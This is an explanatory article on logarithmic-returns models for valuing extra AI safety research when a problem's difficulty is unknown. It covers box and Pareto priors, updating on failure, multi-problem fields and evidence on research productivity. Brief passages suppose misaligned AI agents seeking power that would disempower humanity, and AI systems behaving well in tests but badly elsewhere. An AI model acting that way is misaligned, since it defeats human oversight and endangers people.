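# Logarithmic-returns models of AI safety research under uncertainty about difficulty

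## Effort, difficulty and marginal value

Logarithmic-returns models estimate how much the chance of solving a problem rises with extra work when nobody knows, even to within a factor of ten, how much work the problem needs. With that much uncertainty, each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of success, so one more worker raises the chance by less as the total grows. People concerned with AI safety use the models to estimate the value of an additional researcher and how large their field should be.

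This use of the idea grew out of work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Project, a small group that shared staff with the institute. Owen Cotton-Barratt began writing about projects of unknown difficulty there after studying unprecedented technological risks (Grace, *Conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project*, 2014). His *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) applied the idea to AI safety.

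AI alignment is commonly understood, roughly, as the problem of making AI systems behave in accordance with human intentions or values (Großmann, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, 2026). Some people expect catastrophe if it fails. They think humanity will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and that these agents would be likely to pursue several goals that would permanently disempower humanity if achieved. Sceptics doubt both steps. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), slight misalignment would be unsurprising, but the argument for catastrophe requires a much worse kind, in which agents care far too little about whether humans keep control.

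### Repeatable tasks and one-off problems

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt sets apart tasks that consist of doing a known thing many times, such as giving a laptop to every child. This would be hard, but a planner could estimate the total cost fairly well by multiplying the cost of buying and delivering one laptop by the number of children. Some intellectual work is also of this kind. Pages of text differ, but proofreaders have read enough of them to estimate how long one will take, and they can estimate the time for a 100,000-word book more accurately because the slow and quick pages average out.

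He contrasted the laptops with four problems: building an economically efficient fusion reactor, proving or disproving the Goldbach conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes), producing a machine superintelligence, and writing down a concrete description of our values. In 2014 he thought nobody had a good idea of how hard these problems were, even to within a factor of ten. The problem of describing our values is close to a part of alignment.

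Problems like these need solving only once, since people can quickly look up a theorem that took decades to prove. They also lack a reference class of similar finished jobs from which to estimate the effort required. Research is the central case, though Cotton-Barratt thought that lobbying for a large political change might also qualify. Dividing the problem into sub-questions helps less than one would hope, because a team that has answered nine out of ten may still have almost all of the work ahead if the tenth is by far the hardest.

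One cause can include work of roughly known difficulty and work of unknown difficulty. Malaria charities that hand out bednets know approximately what each net costs and achieves, while researchers looking for a malaria vaccine may be close or very far off. A single project can also mix the two. It may have a core of unknown difficulty plus a routine part that will certainly take 1,000 units of work, or it may have a slow, dependable route that takes 100,000 units and an unknown chance of a shortcut.

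Funders still have to decide what to fund. Ordinary benefit-cost analysis requires a cost, which is unknown here, but a government that funds fusion has implicitly judged its odds of success. Cotton-Barratt aimed to make such judgements explicit so that people could debate them.

### Effort, difficulty and the deadline

Effort here means all the work ever put into a problem, measured in researcher-years. Headcount is the rate at which effort grows. Suppose 100 people have worked on a problem for ten years, for a total effort of 1,000 researcher-years. If the headcount then doubles to 200, effort rises by only 20% over the next year, to 1,200.

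When a field's annual effort grows at a constant rate for a long time, its accumulated effort grows at the same rate, so the ratio between the two stays fixed. At 25% growth a year, for instance, the total to date is always five times the current year's work. This is why people often speak loosely of doubling "the field" when they mean doubling the effort.

Difficulty, written D, is the amount of effort needed to solve a problem. The basic models treat D as a threshold, so effort produces no value until it reaches D and the full value once it does. If D were known, a graph of success against effort would be a single step. Because D is uncertain, the probability of success rises gradually with effort, and after z researcher-years it equals the probability that D is at most z.

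In practice, workers differ and luck plays a part, so the same problem might take 500 researcher-years in one run of history and 900 in another. Cotton-Barratt thought that allowing for this would change the estimates little. He also had to set aside problems that no amount of work could solve. For problems that might be unsolvable, he suggested estimating the value of the work as if a solution existed and then multiplying by the probability that one does.

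Großmann objects more fundamentally that alignment has no D at all. Human values differ between people and change over time, and AI systems may themselves change them, so he expects safety work never to be finished. As an example of the view he opposes, he quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem. That demand makes sense only if there is something like a threshold to cross.

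The models of alignment also need a deadline, which here is the arrival of AI systems dangerous enough to require a solution. Fusion has no such deadline. If the reactor comes ten years late, the world loses ten years of cheap power but still gets the rest, so extra research helps by bringing the date forward. An alignment method that arrives after a catastrophe is worth nothing. The models must therefore estimate how much effort will have accumulated by the deadline, including work that nobody has started yet, and whether that total reaches D.

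The total work the safety problem receives depends heavily on when human-level AI arrives. For his 2015 report, Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the institute how much more work the problem would receive if human-level AI came in 20 to 70 years than if it came within 20. Five of them answered, with ratios of 1.4, 5, 10, 20 and 30. Five guesses by colleagues are weak evidence for any particular ratio, but all of them imply less total work if AI comes early.

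### Belief spread over powers of ten

The difficulty prior is a probability distribution that expresses what someone believes about D before the work is done. For the laptops it would be narrow, with nearly all the probability within, say, a factor of two of the best guess. For a one-off problem it is wide. As a rough test of how wide, Cotton-Barratt suggested that one should not give more than a 30% probability to D lying between X and 10X, for any amount X.

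The test allows at most 30% of the probability in any band spanning a factor of ten. Three neighbouring bands can therefore hold at most 90%, so the plausible range of D must span more than a factor of a thousand. Someone who thinks alignment will almost certainly take between 1,000 and 100,000 researcher-years fails the test, because at least one of the two bands in that range must hold nearly half of the probability. Cotton-Barratt accepted that the 30% limit could be higher or lower, depending on how much ignorance one wants to require.

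The simplest wide prior is log-uniform, which gives equal probability to equal ratios. Under this prior, the difficulty D is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 researcher-years as between 100 and 1,000. Going from 10 to 100 takes 90 researcher-years and going from 100 to 1,000 takes 900, but both raise the chance of success by the same amount, so returns to effort are logarithmic.

### Total, average and marginal value

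The total value of the work on a problem is everything it has achieved. For a threshold problem whose outcome is not yet known, that is how much the work has raised the chance of success. Average value is total value divided by effort. Marginal value is what one more unit of effort would add, and it is the figure that matters to a person deciding whether to join a field or a donor deciding whether to fund someone to join.

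Average and marginal value can be far apart. In an invented example, the first 25 researcher-years on a problem achieve nothing, and each doubling after that adds five percentage points to the chance of success.

| Effort so far (researcher-years) | Chance of success | Average per researcher-year (points) | Added by the next researcher-year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.100 | 0.072 |
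| 200 | 15% | 0.075 | 0.036 |
| 400 | 20% | 0.050 | 0.018 |
| 800 | 25% | 0.031 | 0.009 |

At 800 researcher-years, the average value of a researcher-year is about three and a half times the marginal value. A newcomer who estimated their contribution by dividing the field's chance of success by its size would overestimate it by that factor, and the error grows as the field grows.

The forum post *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* used an average to estimate the impact of one career. It took a 10% chance that alignment researchers avert disaster, in the scenarios where their work matters, and divided it by the expected number of researchers. A commenter pointed out that 500 people would probably have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would have, and suggested assuming instead that each doubling of cumulative effort reduces risk by a fixed amount. The post's author accepted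 the point and added a correction.

Another commenter objected that nobody knows the shape of the curve relating talent to results, and that returns could increase along parts of it. An outstanding researcher might have almost no chance of success alone but a good chance with a whole organisation around them, in which case the people who complete the organisation are worth more than its average member. A threshold problem with a known D is the extreme case. If everyone knew that D was exactly 1,000, the first 999 researcher-years would be useless without the last. This is a good objection to applying a smooth curve to a particular team whose needs are well understood, but it is weaker for a whole field of unknown difficulty, where nobody can say which researcher-year will be the last one needed.

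### Doublings and the natural logarithm

The models use the natural logarithm, written ln, which can be converted into a number of doublings. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each doubling adds the same amount, ln 2, or about 0.69. Dividing the logarithm of a ratio by 0.69 therefore gives the number of doublings in it. In the invented problem, effort of 800 is 32 times the starting point of 25. The natural logarithm of 32 is about 3.47, which is five doublings, and at five percentage points each they give the 25% in the table.

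Mathematicians prefer ln to a plain count of doublings because, for small increases, it equals the proportional increase almost exactly: ln(1.01) is 0.00995. Adding one researcher-year to 800 raises effort by a fraction of 1/800 and so amounts to 1/800 ÷ 0.69, or 0.0018 of a doubling. If g is the gain per doubling (the percentage points that a doubling adds) and z is effort so far, the marginal value of a researcher-year is therefore

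g ÷ (0.69 × z).

Twice the effort means half the marginal value, as the last column of the table shows.

Logarithmic returns also make estimates less sensitive to errors about difficulty. A worked example on fusion in Cotton-Barratt's *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) assumes a 50% chance of success by the time the world has put in 100 times the resources already spent. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, so if the probability is spread evenly, each doubling adds about 7.5 percentage points. If the right multiple were 1,000, there would be ten doublings adding 5 points each. Raising the multiple tenfold therefore lowers the estimate by only a third, but a tenfold error in z, the work already done, changes the estimated marginal value of a researcher-year by a factor of ten.

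### The question the models answer

For alignment, the question is how much the chance of having a solution by the deadline would rise if one more researcher joined, or if the whole field doubled its effort. The formula converts one answer into the other. If the invented problem had a deadline, and the field would otherwise reach 800 researcher-years by then, one more researcher working for ten years before the deadline would raise the chance of a solution by about 0.09 of a percentage point. Most of the dispute is about the inputs, which nobody can measure directly for alignment.

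Cotton-Barratt and a colleague turned the method into an interactive tool, which they announced in *How much does work in AI safety help the world*. It asked users to estimate the total existential risk from developing highly capable AI (the chance that it ends in a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers), the size of the safety community by the time such systems exist, and the share of the bad outcomes that doubling that community would avert. One reader complained that the tool replaced one confusing question with two. Another participant conceded that the new questions were still hard, but found it much easier to have a direct intuition about the effect of doubling a field than about the effect of one person's career, and the reader agreed.

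## Why unknown difficulty gives logarithmic returns on a single problem

An estimate of what doubling a field would achieve applies to a larger or smaller field only if successive doublings achieve about the same. Cotton-Barratt argued in 2014 that we should expect this. He starts from a fixed threshold D and wide uncertainty about it, and adds the premise that belief about D will form a smooth, fairly flat curve on a logarithmic scale, where each factor of ten takes up the same width. Because the curve is fairly flat, each doubling has about the same return.

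### From ignorance to a flat curve

Cotton-Barratt's test of ignorance requires that no factor-of-ten range of difficulty hold more than 30% of the probability. This rules out narrow distributions but does not guarantee smooth ones. A distribution of ten thin spikes, each holding 10% of the probability and a factor of ten from the next, would pass. Extra effort would then raise the chance of success only when it reached a spike.

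He thinks real beliefs will rarely look like that, because great uncertainty smooths them out. He also expects a single peak unless people have specific and distinct ideas about how the work will go. If someone thought alignment would take either one easy trick or a century-long programme, their beliefs would have two peaks, and doublings between the peaks would add little.

A wide, smooth hump changes height slowly, so over one or two doublings it is nearly flat, which makes it close to log-uniform there.

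The curve cannot be flat everywhere, because a strip of constant height and unlimited width would hold more than 100% of the probability. Cotton-Barratt's box model therefore cuts the strip off at two bounds: x, the effort at which the problem could first plausibly be solved, and y, the top of the plausible range. In the example he drew, the box stayed within about a factor of two of the hump over the central range. He called the model crude, but thought it could be a substantial improvement on some of the estimates people had.

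### Three formulas

Write w for the width of the box on the natural-logarithm scale, which is ln(y/x). The box holds a total probability of one, so its height is 1/w. The chance that z researcher-years are enough is the share of the box to the left of z:

ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x).

Doubling z always adds ln 2 to the top of this fraction, so the gain per doubling is 0.69/w wherever one starts inside the box. The marginal chance, which is the slope of the curve at z, is

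1 ÷ (z × ln(y/x)).

Both formulas describe what someone believes before any work begins. Suppose people then spend z researcher-years without success, and would have noticed a success. They now know that D is larger than z, so they discard the part of the box to the left of z and scale up the rest until it again holds a probability of one. The remaining width is ln(y/z), and the chance that the next researcher-year solves the problem becomes

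1 ÷ (z × ln(y/z)).

Suppose a hypothetical problem could plausibly need anything from 10 to 1,000,000 researcher-years. The box spans five orders of magnitude with 20% of the probability in each, which passes the test. Its width w is ln(100,000) ≈ 11.5, so each doubling of total researcher-years within that range adds 6.0 percentage points to the probability of solving the problem, as judged from the start.

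| Effort spent without success (researcher-years) | Chance of success by then, judged at the start | Added by the next researcher-year, judged at the start (points) | Added by the next researcher-year, judged after the failure (points) | Added by the next doubling, judged after the failure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 0.087 | 0.109 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 40% | 0.0087 | 0.0145 | 10.0 |
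| 10,000 | 60% | 0.00087 | 0.0022 | 15.1 |
| 100,000 | 80% | 0.000087 | 0.00043 | 30.1 |

Failure rules out low difficulties and concentrates belief on the remaining ones, so the next researcher-year looks more valuable than that same year did at the start. After 1,000 researcher-years of failure, it looks 1.7 times as valuable. The value of the next researcher-year still falls as failures accumulate, but by a factor of five to eight for each tenfold rise in effort instead of ten.

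The third formula goes wrong near the top of the box. The chance of success it gives for each further researcher-year is lowest at about 368,000 researcher-years (y divided by 2.718), then rises, reaching 0.1% at 999,000. After 999,000 researcher-years had failed, nobody would be so sure that the last thousand would succeed. This happens because the box has a hard upper edge, so the formula is only suitable well below y.

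It can also mislead about the immediate future. Cotton-Barratt points out that an extra $100 spent on fusion today has practically no chance of solving fusion today, since people can see that the solution is not that close. He thinks this matters much less than it seems, because the right question is how the extra money changes the overall outcome. An extra $100 now also raises the total at every later date, including dates when a solution is closer.

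The fixed threshold is a mild simplification. In an alternative model, every researcher-year has the same small, unknown chance of solving the problem, so luck decides when success comes. If belief about that chance is log-uniform between one in 1,000,000 and one in 10, the marginal chance of success at 1,000 researcher-years, estimated before work begins, differs from the one in the box by only 0.1%. This small difference supports Cotton-Barratt's hunch that luck would change the estimates little, though the two models diverge near the ends of the range.

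### The Pareto model

The box needs two bounds, and someone who understood nothing about a problem could supply neither. For that case Cotton-Barratt describes another model. A person with no idea of the scale of D should have beliefs that keep the same shape whether they measure effort in researcher-years or researcher-days, and only power laws have this property. After z researcher-years without success, belief about D then follows a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that D exceeds some larger amount Z is (z/Z) raised to the power α. The chance that the next researcher-year solves the problem is

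α ÷ z.

The shape parameter α sets how thick the tail is, and a small α leaves a lot of probability on very large difficulties. In the box model, 1/ln(y/z) takes the place of α. It equals 0.145 for the invented problem after 1,000 researcher-years.

Under a Pareto distribution, α stays the same after each failure, so the next doubling has the same chance of success however many have failed. In the box, that chance rises with each failed doubling, as the last column of the table shows, because the upper bound gets closer.

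Pareto returns are also only roughly logarithmic. With α at 0.5, the next three doublings add 29, 21 and 15 percentage points to the chance of success as judged today. With α at 0.145, they add nearly equal amounts: 9.5, 8.6 and 7.8. Cotton-Barratt suggested estimating α from a very broad class of problems that people have solved, but he thought most people would find it easier to guess the width of a box.

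Cotton-Barratt took the idea of using a Pareto distribution from Fallenstein and Mennen's *Predicting AGI* (2013), but applied it to research effort instead of calendar time. Fallenstein and Mennen modelled the time until people have a clear idea of how much further progress is needed to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person. They compared this to predicting when a plane starts taxiing to the runway instead of when it takes off. In *New Paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, they conclude that a Pareto distribution justifies much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution with the same median.

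One of their arguments for the Pareto distribution uses Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating an event's probability from past trials. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives the next try a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. For large n this is close to 1/n, which matches the Pareto result with α = 1.

Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to AGI and found it far too optimistic. Counting each year since 1956 as a try, the rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten. Counting months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%, though nothing about the world has changed. (Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, propose a different correction to the rule.)

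Davidson fixes this by choosing the chance of success on the first try, 1/N, based on common sense and comparable technologies. After n failures, the chance per try becomes 1/(N + n/v), where v controls how quickly failures lower it. For very large n this is approximately v/n, so v corresponds to α. Davidson prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1.

Those values look far higher than the 0.145 of the invented problem, but they apply only after failures far outweigh the starting estimate. With his central value of N = 300, v = 1 and the 64 years elapsed by 2020, the chance for the next year is 1/364. Multiplying by 64 gives an effective α of 0.18. Someone who always expected a long project should hardly change their estimate after a short run of failure, and the plain Pareto model cannot represent that expectation.

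People usually have some idea of a problem's scale. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* argues that scale-free reasoning fits only where prior information contains no scale, which one must judge case by case. An atom has a decay time and a person has a typical lifespan, and ignoring them leads to absurd predictions. For alignment, anyone who is confident that a solution is more than a few researcher-years away, or who can name an effort that would surely be enough, has information that the Pareto model leaves out. Davidson accepts that his own framework also leaves out the second kind of information. It excludes any knowledge of an end-point, so it cannot express log-uniform beliefs.

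### Known floors, slow routes and impossible problems

The box model also fails when people know more about a problem's difficulty than it allows. If a project needs 1,000 researcher-years of routine work on top of a core as uncertain as the invented problem, no total below 1,010 can succeed. Doubling the total from 1,000 to 2,000 then adds 40 percentage points to the chance of success, because it covers every core that needs up to 1,000. The next doubling adds 9.5 points, the one after it adds 7.4, and later ones approach the usual 6.0. Returns are therefore nearly logarithmic only well above the 1,010 minimum.

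A known slow route changes the upper end of the curve. If people are sure they could solve the invented problem by brute force in 100,000 researcher-years, the curve is unchanged up to about that point and then jumps to certainty. The doubling from 50,000 to 100,000 adds 26 percentage points instead of 6. This assumes that work spent searching for a shortcut also counts towards the slow route. If it does not, the jump comes later by the amount of work spent searching.

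Some problems may have no solution, but both the box and the Pareto distribution imply that enough effort will always succeed. Multiplying by the chance that a solution exists corrects this for a decision made today, but that chance should fall as failures accumulate. Davidson gave AGI a 10% to 20% initial chance of being impossible. If the invented problem starts with a 20% chance of being impossible, that chance rises to 29% after 1,000 researcher-years without success and to 56% after 100,000. The next researcher-year after the first 1,000 then adds 0.0102 percentage points to the chance of success, instead of 0.0145.

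Allowing for the possibility that the problem is impossible also removes the odd behaviour near the top of the box. As effort approaches 1,000,000 without success, it becomes more likely that the problem has no solution, and the value of further work keeps falling.

### Whether anyone would notice that alignment was solved

Cotton-Barratt wrote that the update on failure holds "if we would have been able to recognise success". The Goldbach conjecture easily meets this condition because other mathematicians can check a proof, and fusion meets it because a reactor either produces cheap power or does not. Success is harder to recognise in alignment. A method that keeps one generation of AI systems aligned may fail on a more capable one, and a system may behave well in every test but badly in a situation the tests did not cover, so researchers could have a working method without knowing it.

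Suppose that, in the invented problem, people would have had a 50% chance of recognising a solution if one had been found. After 1,000 researcher-years with no recognised success, there is a 25% chance that a solution already exists. The next researcher-year has a 0.0109% chance of supplying the first one. That chance would be 0.0087% if the lack of recognised success were uninformative, and 0.0145% if people were certain to recognise a solution. Doubt about recognition therefore changes the marginal value by at most a factor of 1.7 at this stage, but could change it by a factor of five at 100,000 researcher-years.

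Mistaking a failure for a success is more serious, because developers who wrongly believe they have solved alignment may stop the work before effort reaches D and deploy a dangerous system. None of the three formulas includes this possibility, so they all leave out the value of exposing a false solution.

Redefining D as the effort needed to find a method and show convincingly that it works avoids both difficulties. Success is then recognisable by definition, and the update on failure is valid again. This makes D larger, and may give it a floor if the demonstration requires a long and predictable programme of tests. It may also be unclear whether such a demonstration is possible before the dangerous systems exist, in which case the chance that it is impossible matters more than the width of the box.

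### A bad approach or a hard problem

Even when everyone can recognise success, a failure has more than one possible explanation. The box model treats all effort as equivalent, so 1,000 researcher-years without success rule out every difficulty below 1,000. In practice, the researchers may have spent that time on an idea that could never have worked.

*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) presents an economic model of this ambiguity. A solver has one unit of effort per unit of time and can pay a fixed cost to think up a new approach. Each approach is independently either valid, with some probability, or flawed. Work on a flawed approach never succeeds, while work on a valid one succeeds at a random time, sooner on average if the problem is easy. The solver doesn't know which approaches are valid or whether the problem is easy, and wants to succeed as early as possible.

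A solver who knows how hard the problem is should work on each approach for the same fixed amount of time, then move on to a new one and never go back. If the solver doesn't know the difficulty, failure on a second approach is evidence that the problem is hard, and on a hard problem even a valid approach takes a long time to succeed. The first approach's failure then becomes weaker evidence against it, so the solver should sometimes return to it.

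In one of Wu's numerical examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a valid approach succeeds twice as fast on an easy problem. The solver works on approach one until time 1.06, on approach two until 2.12, on both together until 2.25, and then thinks up a third. The solver returns to approach one first because, by Bayes' rule, working on approach two without success raises the probability that the problem is hard from 60% to 69% and the probability that approach one is valid from 41% to 43%. It also makes a new approach less attractive, since that too would probably be slow.

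Total effort can be a poor guide to how much failure should change the estimate of a problem's difficulty. With the same numbers, if the solver puts five units of work into a single approach and fails, the probability that the problem is hard is 50.5%, almost exactly where it began. By then the approach is almost certainly flawed, and work on a flawed approach gives no information about difficulty. If the solver spreads the five units evenly over five approaches and all fail, the probability is 88%. The update in the box model is therefore too strong for a field that has concentrated on a few ideas, and more reasonable for one that has tried many. A funder of alignment research who wants to learn from past failure needs to know how many distinct approaches people have seriously tried, as well as how many researcher-years they have spent.

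Wu's model simplifies difficulty to two levels instead of a range over many orders of magnitude. It also assumes that the solver notices success at once and has no deadline. A deadline would give the solver less reason to be patient with slow approaches.

In the model, if hard problems are slow but solvable, the solver never stops thinking up new approaches, even when they would have refused to start had they known the problem was hard. After long failure, they conclude that all their existing approaches were flawed, their estimate of the difficulty drifts back towards where it began, and thinking up a new approach again seems worthwhile. Wu proves that if hard problems are impossible, the solver stops after a finite number of approaches. Continued investment in new ideas for alignment after many have failed is therefore easier to defend for someone who thinks the worst case is a very slow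 problem rather than an insoluble one.

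## Logarithmic returns across a field of many problems

For a single threshold problem, the logarithmic curve describes only the expected result, and the actual result is one jump. Cotton-Barratt argued that the actual output of a field with many problems should follow the curve too, because its history is a series of jumps that take increasing effort. He called this the law of logarithmic returns, under which returns in areas with many disparate problems tend to rise with the logarithm of the resources invested, over a reasonable range. He meant it as a good first approximation, like Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years.

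Each problem in such a field has a difficulty and a benefit, which is the value of solving it. Cotton-Barratt assumes that difficulties vary fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude and that harder problems are not systematically worth more or less than easier ones. He also assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than the next most valuable one.

Suppose a field has ten problems that need between 1 and 10 researcher-years each, ten that need between 10 and 100, and ten that need between 100 and 1,000, all worth about the same. If difficulty is log-uniform within each group, the easiest group takes about 39 researcher-years in total, the middle one 390 and the hardest 3,900. Researchers who start with the easiest problems will solve ten after about 39 researcher-years, twenty after 430 and thirty after 4,300. Each tenfold increase in effort yields about ten more solutions.

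Across a field of many problems, logarithmic returns come from real differences in difficulty between the problems, so they would appear even if everyone knew exactly how hard each one was. In the box model, they come from uncertainty about how hard a single problem is.

### The order in which people work

Researchers who knew everything about the problems would start with the one that offered the most benefit per unit of effort. If benefits vary much less than difficulties do, the ratio of benefit to difficulty also varies over several orders of magnitude, so the same reasoning gives a central range with logarithmic returns. Researchers who knew only the difficulties would start with the easiest problem. Researchers who knew nothing would do best to work on all the problems in parallel, with equal effort on each. Real researchers have partial knowledge, so Cotton-Barratt expected their choices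 to be less efficient than the best possible order but more efficient than working in parallel.

He tested the parallel case in a spreadsheet. The field has 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest needs one unit of effort, and each later one needs 1.05 times as much as the one before, so the hardest needs about 125. All 100 together need about 2,610 (he gives 2,484, which leaves out the hardest). Because the problems are equally valuable, starting with the best ratio of benefit to effort means starting with the easiest.

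| Total effort | Solved, easiest first | Added by the doubling | Solved, all in parallel | Added by the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 40 | | 5 | |
| 250 | 53 | 13 | 21 | 16 |
| 500 | 66 | 13 | 38 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 14 | 58 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 14 | 81 | 23 |

Working on the easiest problems first gives almost exactly logarithmic returns over this range. Parallel work solves fewer problems at every stage, but its returns diminish more slowly. Logarithmic returns would cut the marginal value to a fifth between 200 and 1,000 units, but Cotton-Barratt found that parallel work cut it only to about a quarter. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, logarithmic returns would halve the marginal value, but it fell by a factor of only 1.4. With 200 problems instead of 100, spread over a wider range of difficulty, the same doubling cut the marginal value by a factor of 1.9, which is close to logarithmic.

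The departure arises because the list of problems is finite. As researchers solve problems, each remaining one gets a larger share of the effort. Cotton-Barratt doubted that real fields behave like this, since work in a field usually raises more questions than it answers. He allowed that the classification of finite simple groups, a project to list every member of one family of algebraic objects, might be an exception.

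The approximation also fails at both ends of a field. After 2,610 units of work, no problems remain. At the beginning, returns are not yet logarithmic even when the easiest problems are solved first. Doubling the work from 20 units to 40 solves eight more problems instead of fourteen and lowers the marginal value by only a third.

### Returns that diminish faster or slower

Logarithmic returns belong to a wider family, called isoelastic, in which a given percentage increase in effort always lowers the marginal value by about the same percentage. If z is effort so far, the marginal value is proportional to

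1 ÷ z^η,

where η (eta) sets how quickly returns diminish. With η = 1 this is the familiar 1/z, and total output is logarithmic.

These returns follow from a Pareto distribution of opportunities, if people take the best ones first. If the amount of work that yields at least q units of value per researcher-year is proportional to 1 ÷ q^(1/η), then a field that has put in z researcher-years has worked down to the q at which that amount equals z. Solving for q gives the formula above.

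| η | Work available when the standard halves | Fall in marginal value when effort grows tenfold | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 3.2 times | rises as the square root of effort |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 10 times | rises as the logarithm of effort |
| 2 | 1.4 times as much | 100 times | approaches a ceiling |

Cotton-Barratt's list of 100 problems is approximately the case η = 1. All the problems are worth the same, so value per unit of effort is one divided by difficulty. Halving the minimum value per unit of effort admits problems up to twice as hard, which roughly doubles the total work available. If there were more hard problems than easy ones, returns would diminish more slowly. For example, if each order of magnitude of difficulty contained ten times as many problems as the one below, output would rise as the square root of effort.

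When someone proposed the Pareto version, Cotton-Barratt at first saw it as a rival to his log-uniform assumption, then accepted that the two describe different quantities. He thought the Pareto assumption suited cases with many ways to spend money that each do a little good. Funding research might be one, because a funder who advertises will find plenty of mediocre research to pay for. He still leaned toward the log-uniform assumption for the underlying difficulty of important breakthroughs. If he is right about both, a funder's returns and a field's returns could follow different curves, in which case an estimate for one would not apply to the other.

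### Discoveries over time

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had stated a law of logarithmic returns in *Scientific Progress* (1978), based on his observation that first-rate discoveries accumulate at a steady rate while the resources that go into science grow exponentially. Logarithmic returns connect the two trends. If effort grows by 7% a year, it doubles about every ten years, and since each doubling adds the same number of first-rate discoveries, each decade does too. Cotton-Barratt derived his prediction from theory and learned of Rescher's work only afterward, when the prediction gave him better search terms.

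Rescher argued that returns are logarithmic because progress depends on ever more powerful and expensive instruments. That could fit particle physics, but alignment has no obvious equivalent to those instruments. Cotton-Barratt's explanation assumes only that problems differ widely in difficulty, so it could extend to fields where nobody has yet measured the returns.

The best historical check is *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001), which compared the number of people working in 19th-century mathematics and physics with the number of first-rate contributors in each. A logarithm fitted except in the early phases, where a square root fitted better. The two disciplines behaved alike, which counts against explaining the pattern by instruments alone. The returns also fluctuated strongly around the trend, which Wagner-Döbler took as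 a sign that science advances in cycles. Cotton-Barratt cautioned that the number of first-rate contributors may be a poor proxy for progress.

The shape of the curve also depends on the quality of the output counted. According to Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)*, Rescher held that about √Q of a field's Q findings of at least routine quality are important. A hundredfold increase in Q would then bring a tenfold increase in important findings. Wagner-Döbler confirmed that higher-quality output grows more slowly. He also found constant or even increasing returns for formulas, theorems and axioms in 19th-century mathematics.

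Drug development is a modern example. Cotton-Barratt noted that the number of newly approved drugs in the US had risen roughly linearly even though resources had grown exponentially. He acknowledged that the depletion of easy discoveries might not be the whole cause, since stricter approval rules, for instance, could have the same effect.

A straight line is convincing evidence for the logarithm only when effort has grown many times over. If effort grows by 3% a year and output is proportional to the square root of effort, the second decade brings only 16% more output than the first, which would be hard to distinguish from a steady rate in a noisy count of discoveries.

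### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Effort has grown that much in several industries. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured research productivity by dividing growth in each industry by the effective number of researchers. It found that doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Crop yields grew by a steady 1.5% a year from 1969 to 2009 while research on them grew between 6-fold and 24-fold, according to *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a critical article in Asterisk that summarises the paper's data. Across the US economy, research effort had grown 20-fold since the 1930s and productivity growth had slowed. Boeing and Hünermund (2020) applied the same method outside the US and got a similar result, according to the research blog Nintil.

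When exponentially growing effort produces steady percentage growth, returns are logarithmic if a given percentage improvement counts as one unit of output. Chip research doubled about four times between 1971 and 2014, or about once every ten years. Chip density grew by about 35% a year, so each doubling of research brought about four and a half doublings of density.

The choice of unit is disputed. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accepts that ideas get harder to find if the level of research is compared with the logarithm of output, but questions that benchmark. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) defends it on the grounds that each discovery shows up as a percentage change in transistor size, so the percentage change should be compared with the number of researchers. The choice hardly matters for crops, because forty years of 1.5% growth raises yields by 80%,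 so even the absolute annual gain less than doubled while research grew at least sixfold. But it determines whether returns to chip research fell or rose, because density grew several hundred thousandfold and the number of transistors added per researcher increased enormously.

Research on AI algorithms, the field closest to alignment that has any evidence, raises the same issue. According to *Our research*, a summary of work by Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, the evidence suggests that a feedback loop in which AI improves AI could overcome diminishing returns. This is compatible with a logarithmic law for percentage improvements. If each doubling of research more than doubles the efficiency of algorithms, and more efficient algorithms can do more research, progress can accelerate even though each percentage point of improvement takes more work than the last.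 The chance of solving alignment cannot compound like this, because it cannot exceed 100%.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) challenges logarithmic returns more directly by counting ideas instead of measuring growth. It tracked patenting by all US firms over 45 years. If returns were logarithmic, patents per unit of research would have fallen as total research grew, but on average they rose. Firms' productivity growth kept a fairly steady relationship with growth in their patents, while the growth that remained after controlling for patents declined.

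Firms might have patented smaller ideas. According to Asterisk's account of an earlier version of the study, the economists checked for this using breakthrough patents, defined as those whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Firms produced three times as many of these per research dollar as in 1977. The ratio for all patents rose by about half, though it varied so much that the economists could not be confident it had risen at all. Asterisk blames the slowdown on markets that no longer reward innovative firms with a larger share. For example, better seeds that farmers did not buy would look like failed research in the yield figures.

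Patents are also an imperfect count of ideas, since firms choose what to patent and their reasons for patenting change. Even so, the results of Fort and colleagues support the logarithmic law better for measured improvements in products than for the discovery of ideas. If returns are not logarithmic for ideas, the patent data and the square-root returns in young disciplines both suggest that they diminish more slowly than the law implies.

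### Is alignment a young field, one problem or many?

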